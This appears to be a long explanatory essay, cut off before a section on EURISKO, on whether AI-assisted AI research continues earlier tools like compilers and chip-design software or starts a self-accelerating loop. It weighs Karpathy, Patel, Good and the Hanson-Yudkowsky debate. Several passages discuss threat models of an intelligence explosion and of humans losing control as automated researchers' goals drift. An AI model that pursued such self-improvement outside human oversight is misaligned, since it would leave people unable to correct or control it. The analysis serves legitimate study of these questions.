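# Recursive self-improvement as a continuum: does AI-assisted AI research differ in kind from compilers, search engines and other earlier tools?

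## What the dispute is about

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more with building the next ones. Programs have helped people write programs since the first compilers, which translate code that people can read into instructions that a machine can run. AI companies now use their models to write much of the code and run many of the experiments for developing the next models. Researchers disagree about whether this continues the development of programming tools or starts a new feedback loop that could keep speeding itself up.

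In October 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had later led AI work at Tesla, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Karpathy had just published nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code covering every step of building a small chatbot. He had found AI coding agents of little help with it and preferred autocomplete, where the programmer starts a line and the model finishes it. Patel remarked that compilers, linting (automatic checks for likely mistakes) and better programming languages had all made programmers more productive without leading to explosive progress, and that Karpathy seemed to put AI tools in the same class. Karpathy replied that he saw a continuum, from code editors and tools that check data types through search engines to AI agents.

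Karpathy's continuum view starts from the premise that AI extends computing, since an AI model is still a program, though a new kind. He argues that nobody can draw a line where AI begins. A search engine ranks pages, and he counts ranking as AI, so engineers who use Google while they build a model are already using AI to build AI. He also describes an "autonomy slider", where at each setting people do a little less of the low-level work and move up one layer of abstraction. A programmer who writes in the language C leaves the assembly code, the low-level instructions, to a compiler, and a programmer who directs an agent leaves the C to the agent as well. He concludes that AI research with AI tools is "business as usual", since humanity has been "recursively self-improving and exploding for a long time".

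I find no one in the debate who seriously contests the history.

Even if no line separates AI from earlier tools, it doesn't follow that AI-assisted AI research is "business as usual". Suppose the owner of a savings account withdraws 5% of the balance every year while the interest rate rises from 4% to 6% in tiny steps. No step looks special, yet the balance shrinks at 4% and grows without limit at 6%. A feedback loop can strengthen just as gradually and still end up behaving differently. Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the interview point by point in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, granted that computing could be seen as a continuum, but added that it was "not obvious what that reframing pushes one towards".

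The break view holds that a system able to do a researcher's whole job differs from every earlier tool because it is itself labour, whereas a compiler only helps people do theirs. A company could run millions of copies to develop better versions of themselves, so the supply of researchers would grow as their research succeeded. Patel applies this view to a future AI that can fully replace a person, and he explicitly excluded the coding assistants of 2025.

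Karpathy answered that computers have been doing labour for decades, and that Patel was assuming a sudden jump with no precedent. Patel pointed to the Industrial Revolution, which by his figures raised economic growth from about 0.2% to 2% a year without any single decisive invention. So neither expects a sudden jump, but they disagree about whether the rate of growth will rise, and Karpathy said he was willing to be convinced.

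### Three meanings of "in kind"

Part of the quarrel comes from the phrase "different in kind", which people use for at least three claims.

Recursive self-improvement can mean that a tool improves the process that makes it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this a feedback loop and notes that most technologies arguably have one. If this is the test, Karpathy is right and the dispute is largely settled.

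Another is that the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. This requires each improvement to speed up the next by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research, with staff and computing power held fixed. The nine economists derive a mathematical condition for this, and by their rough calibration the present loop is below the threshold but getting stronger. They also allow for growth spurts, in which a loop sustains itself for a while and then runs into a limit.

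The remaining claim is that the loop needs no human, but this too is a matter of degree. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a survey of the vocabulary, includes three milestones from the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra: machines can just barely keep a field going without people; losing the machines would hurt the field more than losing the people; and output would go up if the people left. Years could separate these milestones. A company might also keep its researchers after it could do without them, because of regulation or slow adoption.

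A system can meet one of these tests and fail the others. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes Claude writing most of the company's code while people still choose the goals. Claude is clearly contributing to its own successor in a process that still needs people. Counting lines of code cannot settle the separate question of whether that process sustains itself.

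Progress would slow in a laboratory with no human staff if each new idea were so much harder to find than the last that even improving AI researchers fell behind. Cunningham and colleagues make this point against the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 took it as beyond question that machines able to design better machines would bring an "intelligence explosion". Conversely, a laboratory with a thousand researchers could have a self-sustaining loop while keeping all its staff, if its AI tools improved fast enough, because the definition holds the number of staff fixed but does not require it to be zero.

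*'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Karpathy gave an AI agent the 630-line training code of a small language model and let the agent experiment alone for two days. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes, which together gave an 11% speed-up when he applied them to the training of a somewhat larger model. This "autoresearch" comes close to passing the test of human involvement, within a narrow task, because people did almost nothing once the run had begun. It fails the test of feedback because the agent was improving a different and much weaker model, so it did not become any better at research itself.

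Some critics replied that researchers had automated such searches for years under the name AutoML. Karpathy answered that one of the older methods, neural architecture search, was so weak by comparison that it was "in its own category of totally useless". That wording fits a little awkwardly with his continuum view. He was probably talking about usefulness rather than a break in history, but the difference in degree was large enough that he described it as a difference in category. In May 2026 he joined Anthropic, where, according to Fortune (2026), he was to start a team that uses Claude to speed up research on pretraining, the large training runs that give a model its core knowledge. The move is consistent with the continuum view, which never implied that the tools would stay weak.

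### Level, rate and acceleration

People arguing about faster research often confuse three quantities. Productivity is how much a team gets done in a given time, and a tool's uplift is the factor by which it multiplies productivity. The rate of progress is how much AI capability improves in a given time. Acceleration is an increase in that rate.

Suppose a team with fixed staff and computers raises a capability score by 10 points a year. One tool raises the team's output by 20% and never improves. Another has a new generation each year, and each generation raises output by a further 20%. The team would then add the following points.

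| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| A single gain of 20% | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| A gain of 20% every generation | 12 | 14.4 | 17.3 | 20.7 | 24.9 | 89.3 |
| The same, while each point takes 20% more work every year | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 |

The tool with the single gain raises the rate of progress to 1.2 times the unaided rate, where it stays. With the compounding tool, the rate keeps rising, and by the fifth year the team moves two and a half times as fast as it did unaided. In the last row, the tool improves just as quickly, but the research gets harder at the same pace, so an observer who saw only the score would conclude that nothing had changed.

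That last row is close to what Karpathy expects of the economy. Patel asked him whether AI would merely keep growth at 2% a year, as the internet had, and he said yes. On this account, steady progress requires a long run of ever better tools, so neither a large uplift from the newest tool nor a fast rate of progress refutes the continuum view. A rate that kept rising when staff and computing power did not would count against it. Real companies rarely meet that condition. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and growth of that size could raise the rate without any help from AI.

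Whether growth counts as accelerating also depends on the units. An economy that grows by 2% every year adds more goods each year than the year before, so its curve bends upwards and eventually looks nearly vertical. Economists would still call that steady growth, because the percentage does not change. Karpathy can therefore describe an explosion that has lasted for centuries and also deny that growth is about to speed up. By the economists' definition, self-sustaining acceleration requires the percentage itself to rise as the technology improves.

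Mowshowitz disputes this expectation of steady change. Karpathy had guessed that AI methods would change over the next ten years about as much as they had over the last ten. Mowshowitz thought it "rather crazy" to expect the decade to 2035 to resemble the one before it, when investment was so much larger and AI was already speeding up AI research. He gave no measurement of that speed-up, but he would need one to support his argument, because the last row of the table also includes a tool that speeds up research every year.

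*Recursive Self-Improvement*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, distinguishes a series of improvements from improvements in the ability to improve, and says that in the second case each step yields exponentially more than the one before. It leaves out a condition shown in the table, that better tools give bigger steps only if the difficulty of the next step grows more slowly than the tools improve.

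### Strict and loose senses of the term

People have come to use "recursive self-improvement" in all of these senses. In a 2026 note, two researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sort recent uses into three groups: any feedback from a model's capabilities to better models, feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, and growth with full autonomy. They place Karpathy's and Patel's uses in the first group. They found the term so confusing that they stopped using it in a technical sense.

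For most purposes, it is enough to distinguish two senses of recursive self-improvement (RSI). In the strict sense, AI systems design and build their successors without needing humans. Anthropic defines the term this way and adds "We are not there yet". In the loose sense, AI assists the people who build the next AI, and helps more as the models improve. Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, calls the strict sense "maximalist" in his newsletter *Import AI 460* and describes a "prosaic" version, a compounding speed-up of the AI companies' own productivity. He thinks the prosaic version has begun at Anthropic, though he says the evidence is not conclusive, and gives a 60% chance that the maximalist version arrives by the end of 2028. Earlier the same month, *When AI builds itself*, which Clark co-wrote, used the term only in the strict sense. A headline that RSI "has started" may mean either,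 and the two claims need very different evidence.

Simon Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, objects that even the strict sense has moved away from the original. Lermen argues that when the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about RSI in 2008, he meant a single AI that rewrites the algorithm it runs on. Today's models have no special insight into their own workings. An automated researcher would mostly curate data, tune parameters and build better training tasks, much as human researchers do, and it would often be working on some other model. A forum post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, makes the same distinction. It uses "easy RSI" for AI researchers replacing human ones and "hard RSI" for an AI that modifies itself while preserving its memories and goals.

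Lermen cares about the word because he thinks the consequences differ. An AI that understood its own design could notice that its working memory was too small and enlarge it directly. Each round of improvement would be short, and he considers a very fast rise in capability likely. An AI that doesn't understand its own design may notice the same weakness but have to experiment to find a fix, which takes longer. The two cases also differ in whether an AI's goals survive the process. A self-editing AI might know how its preferences are encoded and could carry them over. Automated researchers would have the same difficulty people have now in giving a new model the goals they intend, and each generation could drift further from the last.

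He still expects automated research to speed up AI development substantially, and he expects people to eventually lose control by either route. His distinction therefore gives the continuum view only limited support. If automated researchers work by trial and error on opaque models, their methods resemble those of the people they replace, and much of Yudkowsky's original reason for expecting a sudden break no longer applies. This doesn't affect Patel's reason, which depends on how many researchers there are and how quickly they improve. Both can increase without an AI understanding itself.

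## 1952–1998: compilers and other tools that helped build better tools

The history that Karpathy appeals to starts with programs that write other programs. A computer's processor carries out only elementary instructions, such as adding two numbers or copying one from memory. At the start of the 1950s, programmers wrote these instructions one by one. John Backus, who later led the FORTRAN project at IBM, enjoyed this work. According to Backus (1976), a programmer had to fit the program and its data into a tiny memory and work around each machine's oddities, using only the problem and the machine's manual. A compiler does part of this work, so the programmer can write in a notation closer to mathematics or English.

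### A-0 and FORTRAN

Grace Hopper, a mathematician who worked on the UNIVAC computer, had one of the earliest compilers, A-0, running by May 1952. *The Education of a Computer* (Hopper, 1952) explains the method with the formula y = e^(−x²) sin(cx). The mathematician splits the formula into steps: square x, raise e to minus the result, multiply x by c, and so on. She gives each step the code name of a ready-made piece of program from a library. The compiling routine, which Hopper called "the programmer", fetches each piece, adjusts the memory addresses inside it to fit its new position, and adds the instructions that carry results from one piece to the next. Hopper estimated that, with a well-stocked library, programming took hours instead of weeks.

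Calling A-0 a compiler was generous by today's standards. *Grace Hopper*, a post on the Shape of Code blog, compares A-0 to an assembler and a link-loader, which now do simpler jobs alongside a compiler.

The library created a feedback loop because programmers could add a finished program to it and use that program as part of later ones. Users' experience with compilers created a second loop. Hopper (1955) reported in *Automatic Coding for Digital Computers* that each group discovered what it had wanted only by using the compiler it had just finished, and then wrote the specifications for a better one.

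She also said that analysing a problem, defining it and planning the program took 85% of the preparation time, while coding and debugging, the part her compilers touched, took 15%. A compiler that eliminated that 15% would have let a team prepare about 1.18 times as many programs in the same time. Hopper warned her audience that nobody could yet walk up to a computer and tell it to write the payroll cheques.

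FORTRAN, which IBM released in 1957 for its 704 computer, went further by letting a programmer write the formula for the root of a quadratic equation as a single line. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber et al., 1957) describes one job in detail. After a one-day course, the programmer wrote 47 statements in four hours, and the machine turned them into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. He found one mistake in the output, corrected the statement and compiled again. He estimated that the coding alone might have taken three days by hand, and that the resulting program would not have run noticeably faster.

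The team admitted that one case chosen by a system's own designers is seldom a good measure, and this one made FORTRAN look better than it usually was. In *Automatic Programming*, Backus (1958) gave an average of seven instructions per statement, not counting subroutines, compared with about 21 in the team's example. He also had better evidence on cost, from the careful job records of the Service Bureau Corporation, an IBM subsidiary that programmed under contract. A working instruction cost the company about a quarter as much with FORTRAN as in symbolic machine code. The team had hoped to cut coding and debugging to less than a fifth of what they had been.

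A fourfold saving on programming produced a smaller saving on the whole job. Backus put programming and debugging at between half and three quarters of the total cost of solving a problem by the older method. If that part falls to a quarter of its former cost and everything else stays the same, the total falls to between 63% and 44% of what it was. The same budget would then cover about 1.6 to 2.3 times as many problems.

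That is still far more than Hopper's 15% would have allowed. Part of the difference may come from how each defined coding. Hopper counted fitting a method to a particular machine as programming, which she left to people. Backus and colleagues wrote that the general plan was often a small job compared with devising and coding machine procedures, much of which FORTRAN took over. So the share of a job that a tool can remove depends on the tool as well as the job.

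The team worried more about the quality of the machine code than about the language. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, Backus (1981) recalled that earlier systems had slowed computers down by a factor of five or ten, which convinced programmers that efficient programming could not be automated. The 704 made the task harder because it had circuits for floating-point arithmetic and did it about ten times faster. Older machines had spent most of their time on slow routines for that arithmetic, which hid other inefficiencies. The team believed that programmers might reject the whole system if its programs ran half as fast as hand-written ones. In 1958 Backus reported that users found the speeds about equal.

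His history also describes how the compiler's output surprised the people who had written the compiler. The compiler rearranged calculations in ways that most of them would not have thought of, although whoever had designed the relevant section could always explain the result. The surprise came from many rules, all written by people, acting together on one program.

According to the reports Backus had, by late 1958 FORTRAN was producing more than half of all machine instructions for some sixty 704 installations. This is a good precedent for the continuum view because a program was "writing most of the code" within about a year and a half of its release. But FORTRAN was translating what people had already specified line by line, so the figure shows how widely programmers used it and very little about how much of their thinking it replaced.

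In 1958, Backus closed the same paper by describing a feedback loop between programming tools and what he called the mechanisation of thought processes. Researchers were using FORTRAN to write a chess program and a program that proved geometry theorems, and some of them felt they could hardly have done it in machine code. He expected progress on such programs to produce better automatic programming in return, which is recursive self-improvement in the loose sense.

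### The compiler that compiled itself

The FORTRAN team spent 18 person-years writing its translator by hand, and the resulting program of about 25,000 instructions could not process its own code. A self-hosting compiler can compile itself because it is written in the language it compiles.

An early case is Lisp, a language from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that AI researchers used for decades. Robert Brayton wrote its first compiler in assembly language. According to Blair, who wrote an account of the Lisp compilers' structure, a rival compiler written in Lisp was dropped on the argument that Brayton's would obviously be faster. Blair adds that Brayton's compiler became hard to maintain after he left. An unsigned memo, *The Compiler in LISP* (1959), argues for writing the compiler in Lisp because its writer found changes easier to make in that language, especially large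 ones. The memo also sketches a plan to use version A of the compiler to compile version B.

Timothy Hart and Michael Levin followed that route at MIT and had a working compiler by 1962. Lisp already had an interpreter, a program that runs source code piece by piece without translating it first. Hart and Levin used the interpreter to run their compiler on its own source code, which produced a machine-language version of the compiler. They claimed that no compiler had compiled itself in this way before, though Olsen, in *The First Lisp Compiler*, thinks Donald Knuth's RUNCIBLE might have been first.

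Hart and Levin expected a compiled function to run about 40 times as fast as an interpreted one. The compiler got this speed-up by compiling itself, so why did nobody repeat the step for another factor of 40? The table follows an imaginary compiler through five runs. Only the factor of 40 comes from Hart and Levin. Between the second and third runs, the programmers think of an optimisation, a way to produce better machine code, that cuts any program's running time by a fifth.

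| Run | What does the translating | What it translates | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old source, interpreted | Old source | 40 minutes | Old compiler |
| 2 | Old compiler | Old source | 60 seconds | Old compiler again |
| 3 | Old compiler | New source | 60 seconds | New compiler, in slow code |
| 4 | New compiler, in slow code | New source | 60 seconds | New compiler, in fast code |
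| 5 | New compiler, in fast code | New source | 48 seconds | New compiler, in fast code, again |

The third run produces a compiler that can apply the optimisation to other programs but has not had the benefit of it, because the old compiler did the translating. In the fourth run the new compiler translates itself and gets the benefit. The fifth run goes faster and changes nothing. Both versions of the new compiler come from the same source code, so they follow the same rules and turn the same input into the same output. One of them only gets there sooner. A sixth run, or a thousandth, would give the same program in the same 48 seconds. (The table leaves out the extra time that the optimisation itself takes, which in practice can cancel part of the gain.)

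Each new optimisation therefore speeds up both the compiler and the other programs it compiles, and then the gain stops. No part of the compiler searches for new ideas, so a faster compiler helps programmers find the next one only by shortening the wait for each trial. This feedback is real, but someone who needs a month to invent and test an optimisation will hardly notice that each compilation is 12 seconds shorter.

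Olsen's study of the source code describes two of the rules that Hart and Levin wrote into their compiler. One turns certain functions that call themselves into loops, which need less memory, but it applies only when the function has one particular form. The other keeps track of what is in the processor's main register, so that the compiled program need not load the same value twice. Olsen could see no reason for one of the jumps in the loops that the first rule produces. If the jump is superfluous, the compiler would have kept inserting it however many times it compiled itself, until a person noticed.

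In 1998 Todd Proebsting, a compiler researcher at Microsoft, half-seriously proposed that researchers' advances in compiler optimisation double the speed of programs every 18 years, a claim that became known as Proebsting's law. His method was to compare the running times of typical programs compiled with all optimisations off and with all of them on. He assumed that optimisation made programs about four times faster and that researchers had worked on it for about 36 years. That is two doublings in 36 years, or about 4% a year. He compared this with roughly 60% a year from better hardware. Over 36 years, growth of 60% a year multiplies speed by more than 20 million.

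Kevin Scott at the University of Virginia ran the experiment on standard benchmark programs in *On Proebsting's Law* (2001). He found a smaller gain for programs that work mainly with whole numbers than for those that do heavy numerical calculation, and judged the law roughly right.

The method's weakness is that it spreads the whole difference between optimised and unoptimised code evenly over the years, when the real gains were uneven. Backus claimed that nobody equalled FORTRAN's handling of loops and tables of numbers until the middle or late 1960s, and that the first FORTRAN IV compiler produced worse code than its predecessor. He was judging his own team's work, but if he was even partly right, much of the gain came with the first serious attempt and later progress was slower than 4% a year. The law also leaves out compilers' effect on programmers' own output, which Proebsting suggested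 might be the better subject for research. Neither objection is evidence of a feedback loop that sped up.

### Chips that help design chips

Chip design has a stronger feedback loop because the design tools keep getting faster. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, and engineers drew its layout largely by hand. The Pentium II of 1997 had 7.5 million, which would have taken one person about two centuries to place at a hundred a day.

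Engineers could build such chips because programs did most of the detailed work. Simulators calculate how a circuit will behave before anyone makes it. Placement and routing programs work out where the components go and how the wires run between them. From the late 1980s, engineers commonly used a specialised language to describe what a circuit should do, and a synthesis program, in effect a compiler for hardware, translated the description into components. All these programs run faster on each new generation of chips.

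Recompiling a self-hosting compiler from the same source a second time gave nothing new, but unchanged chip design software ran faster on each new generation of machines. If the software's speed were all that mattered, each generation of chips should have arrived sooner than the one before.

This did not happen, because the task grew too. A chip with twice as many transistors takes at least twice as much work to simulate, and often more, since the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts. Much of the extra computing power therefore went into simulating larger chips. SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chip makers, estimated in the late 1990s that the number of transistors on a chip was growing by 58% a year, while the number that one engineer could design in a month was growing by 21%. At those rates, a company that designed every transistor from scratch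 would have needed about 31% more engineer-time each year. Companies hired larger teams and filled more of each chip with memory and other blocks that engineers design once and copy many times.

Growth of 21% a year would double each engineer's output in under four years, compared with the 18 years Proebsting gave for doubling the speed of compiled programs. But difficulty grew faster than output per engineer. This is close to the last row of the table in the previous section, where tools improve every year and the rate of progress stays flat, except that here the tools fell behind and extra staff made up the difference.

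People also did work that faster computers would not have done for them. They devised the methods used in the design programs and decided what a new chip should be for. Most importantly, they worked out how to manufacture smaller transistors, which depended mostly on optics, chemistry and very expensive factories. Design software helped engineers use smaller transistors but did little to make them possible. A company with perfect design software and an unchanged factory would have produced better arrangements of the same number of transistors.

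### Engelbart's group

In all these cases, the feedback was a side effect. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in California, wanted to build an organisation around such feedback. In his 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect*, he proposed to study how people could solve complex problems better with computers, starting with computer programmers. He chose programmers because a research group that builds tools for them can use the tools itself, so each success makes the group better at its own research. Engelbart called this strategy bootstrapping. He also wanted the group to improve its working methods and training along with its software and machines.

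Engelbart's group tested the plan with government money. They built the oN-Line System (NLS) and used it to write its own code, documentation and reports. In December 1968 Engelbart showed the system to an audience in San Francisco. The demonstration included a mouse, documents that linked to each other, and two people in different places working on the same text while they talked over video.

The group's progress never accelerated in the way the word "bootstrapping" suggests. NLS was powerful but hard to learn, which Engelbart accepted because he expected users to train for it. In the 1970s several members of the group left for Xerox's new research centre nearby, funding shrank, and the institute sold the system to a commercial computer company. Other organisations brought the mouse and linked documents to the public.

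Nobody seems to have measured whether the group produced its later improvements faster than its earlier ones, so it is unclear how strong the loop was while it lasted. However, the loop depended on things the tools could not produce. Better text editing did not bring in grants or keep good engineers from leaving. It also did little to help the group decide what to build next, although Engelbart had hoped that better ways of organising ideas would. People have since used both his project and the compilers as precedents in arguments about machine intelligence.

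### Brooks, Parnas and the work that remains

Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's System/360 operating system, made the general argument in his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*. He divided the difficulties of software into accidents and essence. The accidents come from the tools used to write programs, such as awkward machine instructions or long waits for a computer. The essence is working out what the program must do and how its parts fit together. Brooks thought the hardest single part of this was deciding precisely what to build. He predicted that no single development would improve productivity tenfold within ten years.

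His reasoning is a piece of arithmetic. Let *e* be the share of the work that a tool cannot touch, and let the tool make the rest *s* times as fast. The team's output is then multiplied by

1 / (*e* + (1 − *e*) / *s*)

Suppose half the effort goes into deciding what to build. A tool that does the other half twice as fast multiplies output by 1.33. At four times the speed the factor is 1.6, at eight times 1.78 and at sixteen times 1.88. Each doubling of speed adds less, and even a tool that did its half instantly would only double output. To get a factor of ten, the share of effort the tool doesn't speed up must be a tenth or less, and Brooks doubted that nine tenths of programmers' work was still accidental. High-level languages such as FORTRAN had already removed much of the accidental work, and he noted that most observers credited them with at least a fivefold gain.

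The formula matters for the dispute because it describes a bottleneck that weakens a feedback loop with every round. As the tool gets better, each further improvement adds less to output, so output levels off near a ceiling. On this account, a long series of better programming tools could never make progress accelerate by itself, however good each tool was.

But the argument assumes that *e* is fixed, which the early compilers give reason to doubt. Hopper left people the job of fitting a method to the machine, and FORTRAN automated much of that job within three years of her talk. Still, somebody has to want a particular program, and no improvement in notation settles what it should do, so I think a critic of Brooks would go too far in saying that the "essence" is only whatever the current tools leave over. The ceiling is therefore a good guide to tools that translate decisions into code,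 but not to tools that take part in the decisions.

Brooks was also sceptical about "automatic programming", and quoted the software engineer David Parnas, who had written that the phrase was always "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language than was presently available". Backus's history supports this. In 1954, he recalled, many programmers used the phrase for systems that merely let them write short names in place of numeric codes and memory addresses. A few years later it meant writing in FORTRAN, which people later called simply "programming".

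This is very close to Karpathy's autonomy slider, some forty years earlier. Each new tool looks like the end of programming until people get used to it, and then programming means writing instructions for the tool. The pattern held through 1998 because each of these tools needed a person to state what the program should do in enough detail for a machine to follow. We can't tell from this history whether the pattern still holds when the instruction is a sentence of ordinary English and the machine fills in the missing decisions.

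By the three meanings of "in kind", all the tools helped to some extent to make better tools, and none could do without people. Whether a loop sustained itself is hardest to judge for chip design, because the numbers of engineers, factories and computers all grew at once, and economists only later measured how much research effort that took.

| Tool | Did it help improve the process that made it? | Did the loop sustain itself? | Could it do without people? |
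|---|---|---|---|
| A-0 | Yes, through its growing library and its users' next specifications | No | No |
| FORTRAN | Indirectly, through the programs people wrote with it | No | No |
| Self-hosting compiler | Yes, once for each new optimisation | No, a further compilation changes nothing | For the translation only |
| Chip-design software | Yes, with every generation of chips | Not shown, since staff and spending grew too | No |
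| Engelbart's NLS | Yes, by design | No sign of it | No |

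## 1965–2021: the case for a break with earlier tools, and the case against

A person had to think of a new optimisation before a compiler could apply it. I. J. Good asked what would happen once a machine could do that thinking too. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) answers this in a few sentences, though most of the paper is about how brains store memories and meanings.

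### Good's argument and its missing premise

The argument has four steps.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, in an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

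The third step is fairly safe. If people designed the first such machine, a much better designer should be able to improve on their work. Repeating the step is less safe, because the second machine is a better designer than the first but must also improve on a better machine, which is harder. The explosion follows only if the machines' design ability grows at least as fast as the difficulty of designing better ones, and Good's argument omits that premise.

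Suppose the first machine takes a year to design its successor, and each machine works twice as fast as the one before. If each new design takes one and a half times as much work as the last, the second redesign takes nine months, the third takes just under seven, and the total stays under four years however many redesigns follow. This is an explosion. If each new design takes three times as much work, the second redesign takes eighteen months, the third takes twenty-seven, and each later one takes longer still. The machines still keep improving and people fall behind, as in the first case, but there is no explosion because progress keeps slowing.

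Good was writing about recursive self-improvement in the strict sense. He called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people would ever need to make. His threshold is so high that his argument does not cover a machine that does half of a researcher's job. Someone could therefore accept all four steps and still regard today's coding agents as ordinary tools.

### Hanson's test case and Yudkowsky's reply

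In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about the missing premise in a long exchange of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is their word for a sudden, very fast rise in an AI's abilities.

In Hanson's terms, one kind of tool "aids" another if people use it to improve the other, and these relations can form cycles. When the cycles are short and the aid is strong, he wrote, a set of tools may improve together very quickly. He called this a storm and said that storms usually die out. By his count, at most three in human history had effects large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

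He then imagined a company called UberTool that would pick a promising set of tools, use them to improve each other, keep the improvements secret, and eventually emerge with costs low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that it had even a tiny chance.

The nearest real case Hanson knew was Engelbart's group. He thought Engelbart had about as good a start as anyone could hope for, with a skilled team and a detailed idea of what the tools would look like. Yet the team displaced almost nobody, and its tools did not seem to make it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped the team much, because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why anyone should expect a small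 team of AI minds to succeed with an approach that had failed for Engelbart.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools did not change the brain. They helped people type, cut, paste and arrange their ideas, but the ideas still came from brain circuitry that nobody could rewrite. If each click of the mouse had raised the user's IQ by a point, Yudkowsky wrote, there might have been "a situation on our hands". If Engelbart had overestimated tenfold how much of the labour of writing goes into using the typewriter, an expected gain of 20% would really be 2%. His group was also small, and if a team that creates only 1% of the technology it uses becomes 50% more productive, its overall progress improves by only 0.5%.

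His first calculation is close to the ceiling Brooks described, because thinking is the part of the work that the tool cannot help with. Yudkowsky borrowed the letter *k* from nuclear physics to describe the strength of such a loop. In a reactor, *k* is the average number of new fissions that each fission sets off. In research, it would be the amount of further improvement that each unit of improvement produces. A chain of improvements dies out if *k* is below one and grows if it is above one.

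Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky believed that modern computers made an office worker only 10% more productive than in 1950, even at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky granted that computers helped enormously with some problems, but said that only gains people could reinvest in making still better tools mattered for the self-improvement loop. Hanson also objected to reserving the word "recursive" for changes to the mind, because many past innovations had opened something new to deliberate improvement, which then helped everything else to grow.

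### An attempt to put a number on the loop

Neither man could measure *k* for Engelbart's group, but they came closer to measuring it for chips. Yudkowsky imagined Intel's engineers working with computers that were ten years old, or with computers from ten years in the future. He assumed that computing power usually doubled every 18 months, and guessed that this would take about 19 months with the old computers and 17 with the future ones. If he was right, better chips do very little to speed up the development of the next ones.

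A reader who had worked at Intel disagreed. Chip designers depended so much on simulation, he wrote, that the speed of a design cycle rose almost in proportion to computing power, and machines from ten years ahead would make the cycle hundreds of times shorter. Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't known how much they relied on simulating the physics. But the reader also assumed, to be cautious, that faster computers would do nothing for the manufacturing process, which limits how many transistors fit on a chip. His correction was evidence that faster computers speed up chip design, but not that they speed up the slowest step in the loop.

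Yudkowsky contrasted Intel with an imaginary world in which the engineers, and everyone else, run as software on the chips they make. The first doubling of chip speed takes 18 months. Everyone then thinks and works twice as fast, so the second takes nine months by the calendar, the next four and a half, and so on. These times add up to 36 months, when the calculated speed becomes infinite, so some physical limit would have to stop the process earlier. He did not consider this scenario realistic, partly because it makes minds faster without making them better. Still, it shows most clearly what he thought was new, which is that the engineers' own thinking speed is one of the things they improve. Intel's engineers improve their computers but go on thinking at the same speed.

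The debate also mixed two separate questions, whether progress speeds up and whether a single team pulls ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky noted that most critics doubted the speed of his scenario, while Hanson doubted that it would happen in one place. Hanson listed things that keep competitors close together, such as information leaks, shared standards and the need to buy inputs from each other. He thought leaks explained why farming and industry had left a smaller gap between winners and losers than some earlier breakthroughs had. Yudkowsky wanted to add "recursivity" to the list, meaning how fast a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. Hanson answered that he didn't see why AIs should have more of this cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

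Engelbart's failure is therefore reasonable evidence against a small group being able to improve its tools in private and overtake the world. It is much weaker evidence about whether a whole industry's tools can speed up that industry, because most of the feedback from the group's inventions went to people outside the group. Hanson's history doesn't support steady progress in general either, since he allowed for as many as three lasting jumps in economic growth.

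### Yudkowsky's evidence from evolution

Yudkowsky restated his case in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 technical report that he and Hanson reprinted with their posts. He focused on Good's missing premise and called the question one of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional thinking an AI gains when it uses its thinking to build larger, faster or better-designed minds. He proposed that each side write down the curves it believed in for these returns and state which ones the historical record ruled out.

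Yudkowsky drew much of his evidence from human evolution, as he had in 2008. Natural selection tries changes blindly, yet it went from the brains of early apes to human ones without obviously slowing down. The human brain is only about three times as large as one would expect for a primate of our size. Yudkowsky inferred that better minds had not become drastically harder to find, at least up to the human level. He argued that if blind search had met no barrier there, an intelligent designer was unlikely to meet one.

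This is evidence about the premise Good left out, but it comes from evolution, which works very differently from an engineer improving a computer program. Evolution changed genes over millions of years and could use whatever body and environment it already had. The engineer may face easier problems or harder ones. The evidence also stops at the human level, and the dispute is about what happens beyond it.

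In 2008 Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI either to stall or to improve explosively, because steady progress at a human pace would require exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. A commenter asked for equations with actual numbers before accepting that an explosion was almost inevitable. By 2013 Yudkowsky was asking for much the same thing, though he still thought an explosion likely.

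### EURISKO, a program that could change its own rules

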